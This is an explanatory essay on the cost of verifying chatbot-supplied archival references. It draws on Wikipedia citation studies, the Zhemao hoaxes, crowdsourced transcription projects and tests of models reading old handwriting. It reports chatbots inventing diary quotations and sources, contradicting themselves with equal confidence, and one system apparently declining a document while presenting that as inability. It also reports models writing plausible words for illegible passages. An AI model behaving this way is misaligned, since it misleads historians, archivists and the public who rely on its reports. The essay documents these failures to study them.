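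Much of the difficulty predates chatbots, because finding aids rarely list individual documents. *As AI changes archivists' work, U-M is helping guide the future* (Hindi, 2026) describes an experiment in which Jesse Johnston and Meghan Courtney had students compare ordinary keyword searches with a tool that took plain-language questions and searched finding aids. Such a tool could help people find the right box, but it would have no information about the contents beyond what the finding aid includes.

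A participant from the Rockefeller Archive Center left thinking that the debate was moving from what archives can do to what they should do. Archivists have long avoided describing documents individually, partly because they could not afford to, and automation may change that. The participant also warned that grants for joint projects between archives had shrunk or disappeared.

### Real leads from the same chatbot

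Archivists can't simply ignore archival references from chatbots, because some are accurate. In *The Presence of Absence*, the historian Lorna Waddington (2026) describes asking ChatGPT when *Der Giftpilz*, an antisemitic children's book of 1938, was published. ChatGPT got the author wrong, and Waddington corrected it. In the same session, it produced a claim that Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister, had mentioned the book in his diary. Waddington checked the diary and found the entry.

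In a later session, the model wrote that the diary did not mention the book. In a third, it linked to a neo-Nazi edition, with a tribute to the publisher, that it presented as scholarship. Its wording was equally confident each time. Waddington caught the errors because she knew the subject, and concludes that such failures are "visible only to the people who least need the tool".

Chatbots have led her to Japanese foreign ministry records she did not know existed, and have helped her build archival databases in days instead of months. If checking a chatbot's reference costs £24.92, as in the failed page check at Kew, and one in ten is real, each real one costs about £249 to find. A historian might gladly pay that for an unknown series of records. A library that answers such questions for the public would pay the same amount for the historian's benefit.

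The Goebbels entry also shows the risk of false denials. A user who had started with the second session would have had no reason to look in the diary, so nobody would have noticed the mistake. Archivists learn of an invented document when somebody asks for it, but they receive no request when a chatbot wrongly says that a real document does not exist.

### Can a chatbot say that it doesn't know?

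The ICRC notice overstates one point, that generative AI tools "always produce an answer" and "cannot indicate that no information exists". Current models can indicate this, but not reliably.

In 2026, Jordan Sand, a historian of Japan at Georgetown University, ran a small test unusually close to the Whitby problem (Sand, 2026, *AI Is an Anti-Primary Source Machine*). Sand asked three chatbots what a Japanese schoolgirl, Setsuko S., had written in her wartime diary about Saipan, the Pacific island that US forces captured in 1944. Her family had printed the diary privately in 2019, and it is not online.

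- Gemini Pro described her as a typist working on Saipan and summarized several paragraphs of experiences she never had.
- ChatGPT supplied direct quotations, all of them false.
- DeepSeek answered that it knew of no "widely known public records or verifiable historical sources" for the diary.

Setsuko had in fact spent the war in the Japanese countryside and read about Saipan in a newspaper. When Sand asked Gemini Pro and ChatGPT for their sources, they made up more details. Gemini Pro also presented a real line as the diary's opening, but the line comes from an unidentified soldier's diary that many websites quote. Someone who searched for it and only glanced at the results might have taken them as confirmation.

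Sand had the diary and could check the answers with almost no effort. Almost anyone else would have had to find a privately printed book in Japanese. As Sand acknowledges, the test put one question once to each of three models, so it shows that a model can abstain but not how often any of them does. Measuring a useful rate would take hundreds of questions about offline documents, some real and some invented, and archivists who already knew the answers. Training and testing also affect the rate, since scoring that gives no credit for "I don't know" rewards guessing.

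Waddington uploaded the record of a 1939 conference between Hitler and his commanders to one AI system, which identified the title and date but then responded that it could not process the document. She interprets this as unwillingness presented as inability. Anyone counting how often systems decline to answer would have to separate such cases from those where the system lacks the information.

Many models can also search the web before they answer, and some archives have built assistants that search their own holdings. The archives of the European Parliament and the National Library of Luxembourg both offer one that cites the documents behind its answers. Searching should reduce invented claims about digitized documents, but it does little for undigitized ones. Suppose there is a 50% chance that Tarrant's letter exists, and 4% of the places where it might be are online. Searching those places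 and finding nothing would lower the chance only to 49%. A model's truthful report that it searched and found no such letter would therefore give the user almost no new information.

### Why the old checks don't carry over

Bellesiles and Irving made their claims under their own names. When they were exposed, Bellesiles lost his post and his prize, and Irving lost his lawsuit and went bankrupt. Some fabricators had less at stake, such as the pseudonymous editor behind the Zhemao hoaxes on Chinese Wikipedia, but inventing convincing history used to take time, which kept the number of fabricators small. Someone who sends a chatbot's reference to an archive usually hasn't invented anything and may be as surprised as the archivist to learn that it is false.

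The earlier checkers could also build on each other's work. Once Lindgren had shown that the Providence figures were wrong, other historians had good reason to doubt the ones for Vermont and San Francisco. Robert Churchill and Randolph Roth confirmed parts of the recount, and each published finding made the next check easier to justify. All of this work concerned one book. Evans's team likewise spent two years on one author, and a single well-documented distortion could cast doubt on everything else he had written.

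A false reference emailed to a library concerns one document that one person wants to see, so no prize committee, university or court has a reason to investigate it. The library cannot bill whoever produced the error for the work of checking it. If a librarian spends three hours establishing that a letter is not at the location in the chatbot's answer, the finding goes to one enquirer. Unless somebody publishes it, the next library to receive the same reference has to start again, and the company that trained the model never learns that the answer was wrong.

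## What does Wikipedia show about checking sources?

On Wikipedia, an editor who finds that a reference is false can tag or delete the claim for every later reader. Because the text, references and editing history are public, researchers can also measure things nobody has measured for archives, such as how often a cited source supports its claim and how often readers look at the source. Most of these measurements concern online sources, which are far easier to check than undigitized records.

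### A source that a reader could consult

Under Wikipedia's verifiability policy, readers must be able to check that every statement in an article comes from a reliable published source. Quotations, and any statements that someone has challenged or is likely to challenge, need a citation to a source that directly supports them. The editor who adds a claim has to supply the citation, and anyone else may remove a claim that lacks one. The source doesn't have to be free or online, and editors may not reject a good source merely because it is difficult or expensive to access. Editors who can't access a source can ask other volunteers to check it.

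Tarrant's letter would be a borderline case. A footnote to the policy counts documents in publicly accessible archives as published, so editors are not automatically barred from citing a letter at Kew. But they must rely largely on secondary sources, such as historians' books, and may not combine documents to reach a new conclusion. *Citing sources*, a tutorial for beginners, says outright that unpublished archival findings don't belong on Wikipedia. In practice, editors usually couldn't include the bribed boatmen until a historian had written about them. A checker could then consult the historian's book instead of the archive box, which is much easier but doesn't show whether the historian read the letter correctly.

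### Who can open the source, and who does

A source that readers could consult in principle may still be out of reach for most of them. *Measuring Verifiability in Online Information* (Harder, Velasco and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes technical from practical verifiability. A reference is technically verifiable if it has a valid identifier, such as a book's ISBN, that shows the source exists, and practically verifiable if the article's reader can access the source.

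Harder and colleagues examined 5,000 of the most viewed English articles in a July 2014 copy of Wikipedia. Of 37,269 citations to books, 84.7% had a valid identifier. But only 12.4% of the 10,922 working links to Google Books opened the whole book, while 71% opened a sample and the rest opened nothing. They could confirm free access for only 12.8% of journal citations. The true share was probably higher, because they counted only articles in two free repositories.

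A valid ISBN settles only the first of the four questions about Tarrant's letter, which is whether the reference exists. Harder and colleagues point out that a real ISBN attached to the wrong article would pass their technical test.

Those figures are more than ten years old. *Exploration of automated verifiability checks*, a log on Wikimedia Phabricator, the public task tracker of Wikipedia's software developers, describes a smaller test from 2026. The tester took 300 edits from December 2025 that seemed to add a reference, and found a new citation with a clear claim in 271 of them. Twenty of these had no link, typically because they cited something like a book. A program fetched the linked page for 192 of the 271, or 71%. Many of the other sites blocked the program, though some would probably have opened for a person using a browser.

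Few Wikipedia readers click on references. Piccardi, Redi and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Engagement with Citations on Wikipedia*, logged readers' clicks on English Wikipedia for four weeks in spring 2019, leaving out anyone who edited. Readers clicked on a reference in 0.29% of page views, or about one in 345. Nobody clicked on 93% of the 24 million cited links in that time. About 83% of articles had fewer than 300 views, so at the average rate most of them would have had less than one view that included a click on a reference.

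Readers who click on a reference are not necessarily checking a claim, either. They clicked more often on short, low-quality pages, which suggests to Piccardi and colleagues that people open references when the article lacks the information they want. The data predate chatbots, and habits may have changed, but a later review, *Navigating Knowledge* (2025), still relies on them and gives the total as more than 14 million clicks in a month. Popular articles can therefore get plenty of attention while obscure ones get almost none.

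Editors do most of the checking, and they are already behind. In September 2025, more than 550,000 English Wikipedia articles contained at least one statement tagged "citation needed", according to *Multilingual Reference Need Assessment System for Wikipedia* (2026). An editor can spot a missing citation without opening any source, but finding a citation that doesn't support its claim takes much longer because the editor has to read the source.

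### Ten years of invented Russian history

The Zhemao hoaxes are the closest precedent for a chatbot that invents archival history. Between 2012 and 2022, an editor called Zhemao wrote more than 200 connected articles on Chinese Wikipedia about Russian history, mostly medieval, that mixed real people and places with invented events. She later said that she was a housewife without an advanced degree and was not fluent in Russian or English. She put Russian sources through translation software and invented material to fill the gaps.

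Many of her references looked sound. For example, she cited a nonexistent Chinese translation of Sergey Solovyov's real 29-volume history of Russia. Other editors checked that her articles had proper sources and weren't obviously plagiarized, but they did not check what the obscure Russian sources contained. They assumed good faith, which she encouraged by claiming a doctorate from Moscow State University and using at least four other accounts to create the appearance of support. On one of these, she posed as a doctoral student with expertise in Russian history. Her article on the Soviet deportations of Chinese people became a "featured article", the label for Wikipedia's best work, and translations appeared in the English, Arabic and Russian editions. In early 2022, a veteran editor gave her an award.

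A reader, the Chinese novelist Yifan, exposed her. While researching a book, he came across her account of an invented silver mine at Kashin, a real town. The account described the mine's soil composition and refining methods, but he noticed that Russian Wikipedia's articles on the same subjects were much shorter or didn't exist. He followed a citation about medieval mining and found an article about modern automated mining. He then asked Russian speakers to check other references, and they found that some of the pages and editions did not exist.

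Yifan published his findings in June 2022. Zhemao apologized the same month, and editors blocked her accounts and deleted most of the articles. Volunteers went through her edits to more than 300 articles, some with help from specialists, and were still working a month later.

Her articles contained fabricated references and citations that did not support the text. But Yifan found his first clue with almost no work, by comparing two editions of Wikipedia. Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) built CLAIRE, a tool that makes similar comparisons within one edition. It looks for claims that may contradict each other and shows the evidence to a human editor. Such comparisons work only when a second account of the same events exists, and an encyclopedia is unlikely to mention Tarrant's boatmen.

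### What Wiki Education found

Wiki Education is a non-profit whose programmes, many of them university courses, bring in about 19% of new active editors on English Wikipedia. Its staff had noticed more and more text with signs of chatbot writing. *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, its January 2026 post, describes what happened when staff checked that text.

They used Pangram, a commercial AI detector, to check all 3,078 new articles produced through the programmes since 2022. It flagged 178 (5.8%), none from before the launch of ChatGPT. About half the staff then spent a month in summer 2025 reviewing the flagged articles.

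More than two thirds of the articles failed verification because they cited real, relevant-sounding sources that didn't include the information. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence had this problem. Only 7% of the articles, about 12, had the invented sources the staff had expected to find, so a checker who confirmed only that the sources existed would have passed the other 93%.

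Wiki Education concludes that its staff would spend far more time verifying an AI-written article than researching and writing one themselves. This is an exception to the idea that checking is easier than producing, and it is notable because many of the sources were presumably easy to reach. A likely reason is that a writer can take claims directly from a source, while a checker may have to read the whole source to be sure that a claim isn't there.

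Almost immediately after the review, the staff started running new edits through Pangram and emailing participants whose text it flagged. Based on the earlier trend, they had expected about 25% of participants to add AI text to live articles in autumn 2025. Pangram flagged live edits by 5% of the 6,357 new editors. But the 25% was a projection, and the staff had no comparison group that did not get emails. Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026), an update from July, puts the share of flagged content in its student programme at just above 10%, down from a peak in spring 2025. This is higher than 5% partly because it includes drafts and exercises, where most of the flags occur.

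Fewer flags could mean that students used chatbots less or that they disguised the text better. Researchers working with Wiki Education ran student edits from 2015 until the launch of ChatGPT through Pangram, which correctly classed all of them as human. That is good evidence that Pangram rarely flags finished prose written by people, although it did wrongly flag bibliographies and outlines. But Wiki Education has no good way to measure how much AI text Pangram misses. The later figures also count flags rather than failed citations, so they don't show how much the articles' accuracy improved.

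### How often do human citations fail?

The review's main weakness is that the staff did not check unflagged articles in the same way. People also cite sources that don't support what they write, so the failure rate among flagged articles means little without a rate for human-written articles to compare it with.

*How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (Walden, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study that could supply a baseline. The researchers split the text of 1,485 biographies into short claims and had GPT-4o-mini compare each claim with the web page cited for it. The cited pages did not support 26.5% of the claims in the body of the articles. Some of those claims may have had support in books or paywalled articles, which the study left out. The judgements are also rough, since the researchers agreed with each other only moderately when they assessed 160 claims by hand (0.54, where 1 is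 perfect agreement).

The Wikimedia tester judged citations by hand. Of the first 51, all from editors with fewer than ten edits, about 30% fully supported the claim, 25% partly supported it and 25% did not support it. The rest led to pages that were in another language or wouldn't open. Beginners are a better match for Wiki Education's students than the average editor, but some of these beginners may have used chatbots too. The tester was also strict. A typical sentence contained four or five facts, and the tester rated the support as partial if the source lacked even one date.

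The volunteer editor Alaexis reports a much lower figure in *AI Source Verification*, the page for a citation-checking tool. In Alaexis's tests, 2% to 5% of references had a genuine problem. Since the tool misses about 30% of bad citations, the true rate in those articles may have been nearer 3% to 7%. For scholarly citations, an earlier manual check cited in *How Are Citations Wrong?* (2026) estimated that 25.4% contained an error and 11.9% contained a major one.

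These rates are for single claims or citations, whereas Wiki Education counted articles. If a human-written article has 20 cited claims, each with an independent 5% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If one bad citation were enough for an article to fail, a failure rate of two thirds would therefore be unremarkable.

The better evidence against the chatbots is that in most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence failed verification. None of the baselines comes close to that, so AI-written articles were probably much worse than human ones, but the size of the difference is unknown. Mixing in 50 unflagged articles from the same courses, without telling the reviewers which were which, would have given a direct comparison for a little over a quarter more work.

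### Software that reads the source

If a claim and its source are both online, a program can do some of the reading. *Improving Wikipedia Verifiability with AI* (Petroni, Broscheit and colleagues, 2022) describes an early example, SIDE, which was trained on millions of existing Wikipedia citations. SIDE splits a cited web page into passages and scores how well each one supports the claim. If the best score is low, it looks for a better source among 134 million web pages.

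SIDE's developers tested whether its low scores identified citations that editors had tagged as failing verification. At a strict setting, about 90% of the citations SIDE flagged were bad, but it flagged only 15% of the bad citations in the test. The good citations came from featured articles, so the two groups were probably easier to tell apart than they would be in ordinary articles.

SIDE's developers also paid crowd workers to judge whether citations supported their claims, showing them one passage from each source. The developers then looked more closely at 136 citations for which the workers had found no evidence. The text of 30% of the sources fully supported the claim, so a person judging from an excerpt can evidently reject a good citation. In a test with Wikipedia users, 21% preferred SIDE's citation, 10% preferred the existing one and 39% had no preference, according to Scientific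 American.

SIDE is now mainly of historical interest, because volunteers have built newer checkers on general-purpose language models. With Alaexis's tool, an editor clicks on a reference, and a model compares the claim with the text of the source. The tool detects about 70% of bad citations and wrongly flags fewer than 15% of good ones. How useful that is depends on how many citations are bad to begin with:

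| Bad citations per 1,000 | Bad ones flagged | Good ones flagged (at most) | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 35 | about 142 | about 20% |
| 250 | 175 | about 112 | about 61% |

Most of the tool's flags in ordinary articles may be false alarms, as Alaexis warns. The tool should work better on text that someone already has reason to distrust.

SIDE and Alaexis's tool both need the text of the source. SIDE handled only web pages, and Alaexis's tool can't fetch offline sources, although a user can paste in the text. For Tarrant's letter, the user would first have to order a copy and read the handwriting, and those steps take most of the effort.

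### Making somebody else do the checking

Language models make complex tasks on Wikipedia easier to take on but shift the work of evaluating and verifying the results onto editors, according to a study by Zhou and colleagues cited in *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (2026). Since August 2025, English Wikipedia's editors have adopted several rules that shift some of that work back or make it unnecessary.

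The first change made deletion faster. heise online's *Wikipedia responds to AI flood with new rapid deletion policy* explains that deleting an article normally requires a seven-day discussion. Under the new rule, an administrator can immediately delete an unreviewed AI article if it contains leftover chatbot phrases such as "Here is your Wikipedia article on", or if it cites papers that don't exist or are plainly unrelated. Slashdot's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt 'Speedy Deletion' Policy for AI Slop Articles* gives the example of beetle research cited in a computer science article.

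Under the faster process, the community loses a week in which somebody might have rescued a worthwhile article. The process also catches only faults that an administrator can see quickly. Most of the articles in Wiki Education's review cited real, relevant sources and would have survived it. Wikipedia's information page on large language models says the criteria for using it "seldom apply".

The second change was a ban on AI-generated text. A November 2025 guideline, quoted by Willison (2025), said only that editors should not use language models to write new articles from scratch. On 20 March 2026, editors extended this to any use of a model to generate or rewrite article text, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. Basic copyediting and translation remain exceptions. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) reports that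 more than 40 editors took part in the discussion and that support was overwhelming. German Wikipedia had adopted its own ban in February.

The ban lets editors ask whether a model wrote the text instead of whether the source supports it. If they are reasonably certain that a model did, they can act without finding a false sentence. This saves a lot of reading, but it also removes accurate AI text and does nothing about false claims by human writers. Editors also have to recognize AI text, and heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist* notes that some people write like a chatbot.

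Wikipedia's guideline on presumptive removal of AI-generated content goes further for editors with an established history of AI use. Under certain conditions, others may undo a series of their edits without reviewing them. Anyone may restore the text, but must first check the content and its sources. Removing a claim then takes about as little effort as generating it, and a true claim disappears if nobody is willing to verify it. If confirming a claim took £61 and six weeks, as it would for Tarrant's letter, few people would volunteer.

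Editors chose a different approach for the Open Knowledge Association (OKA), a non-profit that pays people to translate Wikipedia articles with AI. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles* describes a draft about the La Bourdonnaye family that cited a specific page of a book. The editor Ilyas Lebleu checked the page and found no mention of the family. An OKA job advertisement offered $397 a month and expected 5 to 20 articles a week, or roughly $5 to $18 an article. At that pace, a translator could publish 200 articles in 10 to 40 weeks, whereas Zhemao took ten years. OKA's founder, Jonathan Zimmermann, told 404 Media that translators are paid by the hour and have no fixed quota.

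An OKA translator who receives four justified warnings within six months for text that fails verification now faces a block at the next offence. Editors may then delete the translator's work unless somebody in good standing takes responsibility for it. This gives translators a reason to check their own work, and those who do can keep translating. But the block depends on somebody finding five failures. If one citation in ten were bad and editors checked one in a hundred, a translator would publish about 5,000 citations, on average, before editors found the fifth bad one.

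Wiki Education requires contributors to supply the evidence for their claims. If Pangram flags text in a live article, the staff remove it and ask the participant to confirm each claim by quoting the source paragraph it summarizes. The text can return only if the participant does so. Someone who wrote from the source should have the paragraph available, and the reviewer has to read only one paragraph per claim instead of a whole book. But an honest student who has returned the book to the library may lose a sound contribution.

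If the source is online, the reviewer can also search it for the quoted words and find out within seconds whether they are there. If it is offline, the quotation is only as trustworthy as the person who sent it, and a student who pasted in a chatbot's claim could paste in a chatbot's quotation too. A participant who had been to the archive could easily photograph Tarrant's letter, but someone who hadn't could still send a convincing paragraph in 1840s English, and the reviewer couldn't tell whether it was real without seeing the letter.

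## Can volunteers and machines make archives readable cheaply?

If the Whitby customs letters were online as images with searchable text, a reviewer could look for Tarrant's sentence in a few seconds. Somebody would first have to photograph the pages and turn the handwriting into text. Volunteers have transcribed scanned manuscripts for more than a decade, and software can now read many of them too.

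### One person transcribes, another checks

In 2010 University College London (UCL) launched Transcribe Bentham, which asks volunteers to transcribe the papers of the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, about 100,000 pages in all. A volunteer types out a page beside its image and adds codes for features such as deletions. A staff member then compares the text with the image, corrects it and approves it.

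Causer, Grint and colleagues (2018), in *‘Making such bargain’*, counted the corrections staff made to 4,364 transcripts that volunteers submitted between October 2012 and June 2014. Staff changed about 1% of the words, or three on an average page of 271. They made no changes to the text of 46% of the transcripts and ten or more to 8%, typically because the volunteer had missed a passage or could not read it. On one page, staff changed "respects" to "reports" and "Brumbury" to "Bunbury".

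The 1% covers only the errors that staff noticed. In the second part of the study, checking a page of about 248 words took 141 seconds on average, including fixing the codes. That is quick for difficult handwriting, and Causer and colleagues themselves call approval an "impressionistic and subjective judgement".

Each of those checks cost about £0.97 of a senior researcher's time. Transcribing the page from scratch would have taken the same researcher about 45 minutes and cost £18.35, or 19 times as much. Checking is cheaper here because the checker has the evidence and the text side by side.

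The start-up costs were large, however. Two funders put £589,000 into the project, including about £192,000 for digitizing the papers and £80,000 for software. The grants come to about £31 for each of the 19,287 manuscripts that volunteers had worked on by November 2017, which is more than the researcher would have cost. If volunteers transcribe everything that was outstanding in 2014, the figure falls to about £8.

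Whether volunteers and machines can make archives readable cheaply depends on how many volunteers stay. Causer and colleagues projected that the work could be finished by 2025 if volunteers kept up their early 2014 pace of 5,564 pages a year. But the team's totals show that volunteers added only about 2,640 pages a year between September 2014 and November 2017, close to the slower pace at which the team projected the work would finish in 2036.

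Transcribe Bentham's most active volunteers did not want to check other people's work, so paid staff continued to do it. In the Library of Congress' By the People programme, volunteers do check each other's work. One transcribes a page and a second either marks it complete or reopens it for more edits, a member of the library's staff told Federal News Network. Once volunteers have finished a campaign, staff do only a "quick spot check", according to the Library of Congress' *Campaign closeouts and Review Month re-cap* (2021).

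Reviewing lagged behind transcribing at first. After a year, volunteers had completed 31,000 pages and another 55,000 were waiting for review, according to a post by the Library of Congress (2019). By November 2021 the backlog had grown to 102,000, but volunteers had completed 392,000. Algee and Shelton, in *The impact of crowdsourced transcriptions from the Library of Congress*, put five years' output at over 630,000 pages. These figures count pages, so they don't show how many mistakes volunteer reviewers catch.

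### Several readings merged into one

Zooniverse, a platform for volunteer research, traditionally has several people do the same task without seeing each other's answers. When volunteers transcribe handwriting, a program aligns their versions of each line word by word and keeps the most common word in each position.

One argument for this design is that a majority of readers is wrong less often than a single reader. Suppose three readers each misread 5% of words, and their mistakes are independent. The probability that exactly two misread the same word is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95, or 0.71%, and the probability that all three do is 0.05³, or 0.01%. The majority can be wrong only in these cases, so it is wrong on at most about 0.7% of words. The true rate is lower, because two readers who misread a word differently don't form a majority.

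If half of each reader's mistakes are common to all three, they agree on the same wrong reading for 2.5% of words. Adding more readers with the same weakness cannot bring the error rate below that.

| Readers | Wrong majority, all mistakes independent (at most) | Wrong majority, half of mistakes shared (at most) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 2.5% |

On a page of 271 words, three readers would leave about two errors in the first case and seven in the second. Extra readers help only when their mistakes are independent, but mistakes often have a common cause on the page. Modern readers tend to read the old long "s" as an "f", for example, and a blot hides the same letters from everyone. Shared mistakes are also hard to find, because comparing the readers' transcriptions shows no disagreement.

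Merging volunteers' transcriptions can create errors that no volunteer made. Blickhan, Krawczyk and colleagues, in *Individual vs. Collaborative Methods of Crowdsourced Transcription*, give an example from a collection of American anti-slavery letters. Three volunteers read a phrase as "I cannot think" and a fourth as "I can not think". The program put the extra "not" in its own column and produced "I cannot not think", which reverses the meaning. The line still averaged 3.3 agreeing readers per word, above the project's threshold of 3 for treating a line as complete.

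In 2018 they used the same letters to test whether having volunteers work independently was worth the extra effort. One group of volunteers worked alone, while the other could see earlier readings of a line and accept or edit them. An expert transcribed 19 pages from five of the letters for comparison. The second group came closer to the expert's text on 14 pages and tied on one. It finished all its letters in about ten months, when the first group was less than half done.

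The arithmetic assumes that every reader attempts every word and that the merging works, so this result doesn't refute it. Many volunteers working alone skipped hard passages, and some lines never got enough readings. The merging program also ran closely spaced lines together and turned part of the expert's transcription into nonsense. Those problems explain some of the worst pages, but the second group still did better when Blickhan and colleagues left out the three worst.

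The second group's agreement is harder to interpret, however, because members who opened an earlier reading submitted it unchanged about 81% of the time. Three matching versions might therefore be one person's reading that two others simply accepted. With only 19 pages, the experiment can't show how often volunteers accepted a plausible mistake.

A project on English wills from 1540 to 1790 used software for the first reading. Three volunteers then compared each line with the image so that staff could look into disagreements. Vine (2025) reports in *Project Progress Update December 2025* that 4,969 users checked 436,638 lines in a year and transcribed another 77,761 from scratch. The team used the corrections to improve the software until it was accurate enough to produce the final transcriptions.

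Vine notes that names are especially hard to read because the surrounding words give few clues. If software read "Tarrant" as "Tennant" and all three volunteers accepted the error, the staff would have no disagreement to investigate.

### How well machines read old handwriting

Two kinds of software can transcribe handwritten documents. Traditional handwritten text recognition learns from transcribed pages to match marks to letters. Vision-language models, the kind behind chatbots that accept pictures, generate a transcription from the image and rely more on what they have learned about language.

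Researchers usually measure the accuracy of both volunteer and machine transcriptions by character error rate, which is the number of characters that must be inserted, deleted or changed to correct the text, divided by its length. The share of wrong words is normally three to four times higher, according to *Unlocking the Archives* (2024), because one wrong letter makes the whole word wrong. Professional transcription services guarantee that 99% of words will be right, but only if the image and the handwriting are clear.

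The results vary enormously with the document. Boillet, Tarride and Kermorvant (2026), in *METATR*, tested systems available in early 2026 on 453 images in 29 languages. The two best on handwriting were Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, with these character error rates:

| Handwritten pages | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Modern English | 4.0% | 4.4% |
| English manuscripts from the DIY History project | 4.3% | 3.6% |
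| French parish and civil records, 1600–1800 | 10.2% | 13.0% |
| Dutch ship journals, 16th–18th century | 49.7% | 27.8% |
| All handwriting in the test | 28.5% | 31.2% |

Most of these sets contain only ten or twenty images, and all come from existing datasets, some of which may have been in the models' training data. Newer models may also do better. Still, Tarrant's letter would probably belong near the top of the table, since it is in English and fairly recent. The review *Quid est VERITAS?* (2026) cites a 2024 study that found character error rates of 5% to 7% on 18th- and 19th-century English manuscripts.

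Training a system on the documents in question helps with harder handwriting. *Democratizing the medieval English legal tradition* (2026) reports that no off-the-shelf model could produce a useful transcription of its medieval court records. A system trained for the purpose got 21% of words wrong. A simple model of which words tend to follow each other cut that to 18%, and correction by Gemini 3 Pro lowered it to 12%, though it made one of the cases worse.

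Machines can already transcribe printed text about as well as paid humans. In *Multimodal LLMs for Historical Dataset Construction from Archival Image Scans* (2025), an older Gemini model transcribed German patent lists from 1877 to 1918. Its text was closer to a perfect transcription than the research assistants' text in 27 of 41 files.

The best cost figures are also for print. Dahl, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The American Medical Directory Panel*, extracted the entries for about 140,000 US doctors from a 1912 directory and about 150,000 from the 1921 edition. Processing the pages with commercial text recognition and a language model cost about €0.03 each. A company that had each page typed twice charged €14.70 a page, about 490 times as much. The €0.03 excludes the time researchers spent building the system and reviewing its output.

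Nobody knows how many mistakes the typists made, so Dahl and colleagues could measure only how often the machine agreed with them. Their best method matched about 98% of the typists' records. Some machine errors affect many records at once. For example, a misread town heading puts every doctor listed under it in the wrong place.

Handwriting probably costs more to process than print, but machines can still read it quickly. In tests by Boillet and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro was the slowest of the commercial models and took about ten seconds per 100 words. At that speed it would read an average Bentham page in half a minute, compared with 45 minutes for the researcher.

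### Wrong readings that look right

When older transcription software misreads "smugglers", it often produces something like "smugg1crs", and a reader who sees that knows to check the image. A vision-language model might write "strangers" instead. The sentence would still make sense, so a reader might not notice that the original letter mentioned smugglers.

*When Low CER is Not Enough* (Gardella, Mariño and colleagues, 2026) reports many errors of this kind in files from Uruguay's military dictatorship of 1973–1985. The files are mostly typewritten, which should make them easier to read than handwriting, but the scans come from poor microfilm. Models swapped one person's name for another's and one country for another, usually where the original was clearly legible. They also added people to lists of names. In one example with no readable text on the page, most of the models shown wrote plausible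 words, although the standard instructions told them to mark such passages as illegible.

These errors barely affect the usual scores, because a wrong surname changes only a few characters. The model with the lowest median character error rate, 1.72%, had a mean of 11.17% because it failed badly on a small number of pages. A checker who knows only the median can't tell whether a given page is one of them. A plausible but wrong name could be worse than a missing one for human rights investigators, who use these files to identify victims.

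*CHURRO* (2025) describes an extreme case in which a model that could not read an 18th-century Dutch letter produced the Dutch for "This is a letter". The output was true but included none of the letter's contents.

The likely cause is that the models rely on which wording is probable. *Reading or Guessing?* (2026) tested this by altering characters in printed Ancient Greek and Arabic, so that the correct transcription was no longer the probable one. Every vision-language model reproduced the altered text less faithfully than either traditional system did.

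Both people and models sometimes misread handwriting by transcribing what seems likely instead of what is on the page. In *WildHandBench* (2026), a test of handwritten text, tables and formulas, such guesses accounted for 49% of the humans' errors and 63% to 79% of the models'. Humans scored 77.09% and the best model scored 71.85%.

A model asked to check the sentence about Tarrant and the bribed boatmen may be strongly biased towards finding those words in the letter. These studies did not test this, but having the model transcribe the page before it sees the claim would be a sensible precaution.

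A second reading by different software can also help. Dahl and colleagues combined a language model with fixed rules for dividing up the text, which matched more of the typists' records than either method did alone. However, both methods used text from the same recognition software, so a letter it misread could cause errors in both. Dahl and colleagues therefore treat agreement between the two as weaker evidence than agreement between independent readings, just as shared mistakes limit the value of extra volunteers.

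How accurate a transcription needs to be depends on the task. *Which papyrus HTR is good enough?* (2026) measured how transcription errors affected four scholarly tasks on Greek papyri. One task still worked with 20% of characters wrong, while another needed an error rate as low as 3%. Similarly, a rough transcription may be enough to find Tarrant's letter, since a search could match "Tarrant", "Whitby" or "boatmen", but somebody should look at the image to confirm that he reported a bribe.

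### Somebody has to scan the page first

Volunteers and software both need an image of a page to transcribe it, and images are now the expensive part. If the £192,000 that Transcribe Bentham spent on digitization covered all 100,000 pages, each page cost about £1.92. That is similar to the £1.52 a page that the archive at Kew charges for copies, and dozens of times the €0.03 cost of reading a page of the medical directory.

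An existing scan may also not be good enough. The public scans of the directory were so poor that Dahl and colleagues used new photographs taken by librarians. In the Dutch letter that the model failed on, the page curved into the spine of a bound volume, which caused many errors near the fold. A flatter image would have helped, but flattening an old binding can damage it. Fragile records tend to cost more to scan because they need slower, more careful handling.

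The US National Archives aims to increase the number of pages it has online from 500 million in 2026 to 750 million in 2030, according to its *FY 2027 Annual Performance Plan*. At that average pace of 62.5 million pages a year, scanning the remaining 12.5 billion of its roughly 13 billion pages would take 200 years. To finish by 2050, the agency would have to scan about 520 million pages a year, more than eight times as many as it plans. Both calculations ignore new records, although the agency expects its holdings to grow every year.

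In the meantime, the agency's plan gives priority to records "of high interest to the American people", and its page count includes releases ordered by the president or required by law. The agency also relies partly on public-private partnerships to reach its targets, and private partners may prefer records with a large audience. These are reasonable ways to serve the public with a limited budget, but they leave routine correspondence like Tarrant's until late.

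Some records can't go online even if somebody pays to scan them. Staff at the US National Archives must review many files under freedom of information law and other statutes before releasing them, and the plan describes the backlog of requests as "exceptionally large". The agency aims to increase this review work by 1% in 2028, against a baseline it has yet to set. It hopes AI tools will speed up the reviewing, but in 2026 it was still researching what to buy.

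The Uruguayan files already exist as images of more than three million pages. The country's human rights institution authorized the release of 175 of them, after a manual review to exclude sensitive personal information. Even for those, Gardella and colleagues used only models they could run on their own computers, because of the archive's privacy requirements. An archive with similar rules could not send its pages to a commercial chatbot, however cheap or accurate it was.

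### Which steps of a check are now cheaper?

A letter that is already online now takes much less time to find and read. Searching machine transcriptions can replace hours of turning pages, and a checker can compare a transcription with the image in a few minutes. Searchable text would also help the checker find the reply from London or a later inquiry into the boatmen, but someone would still have to decide whether those records proved the bribe.

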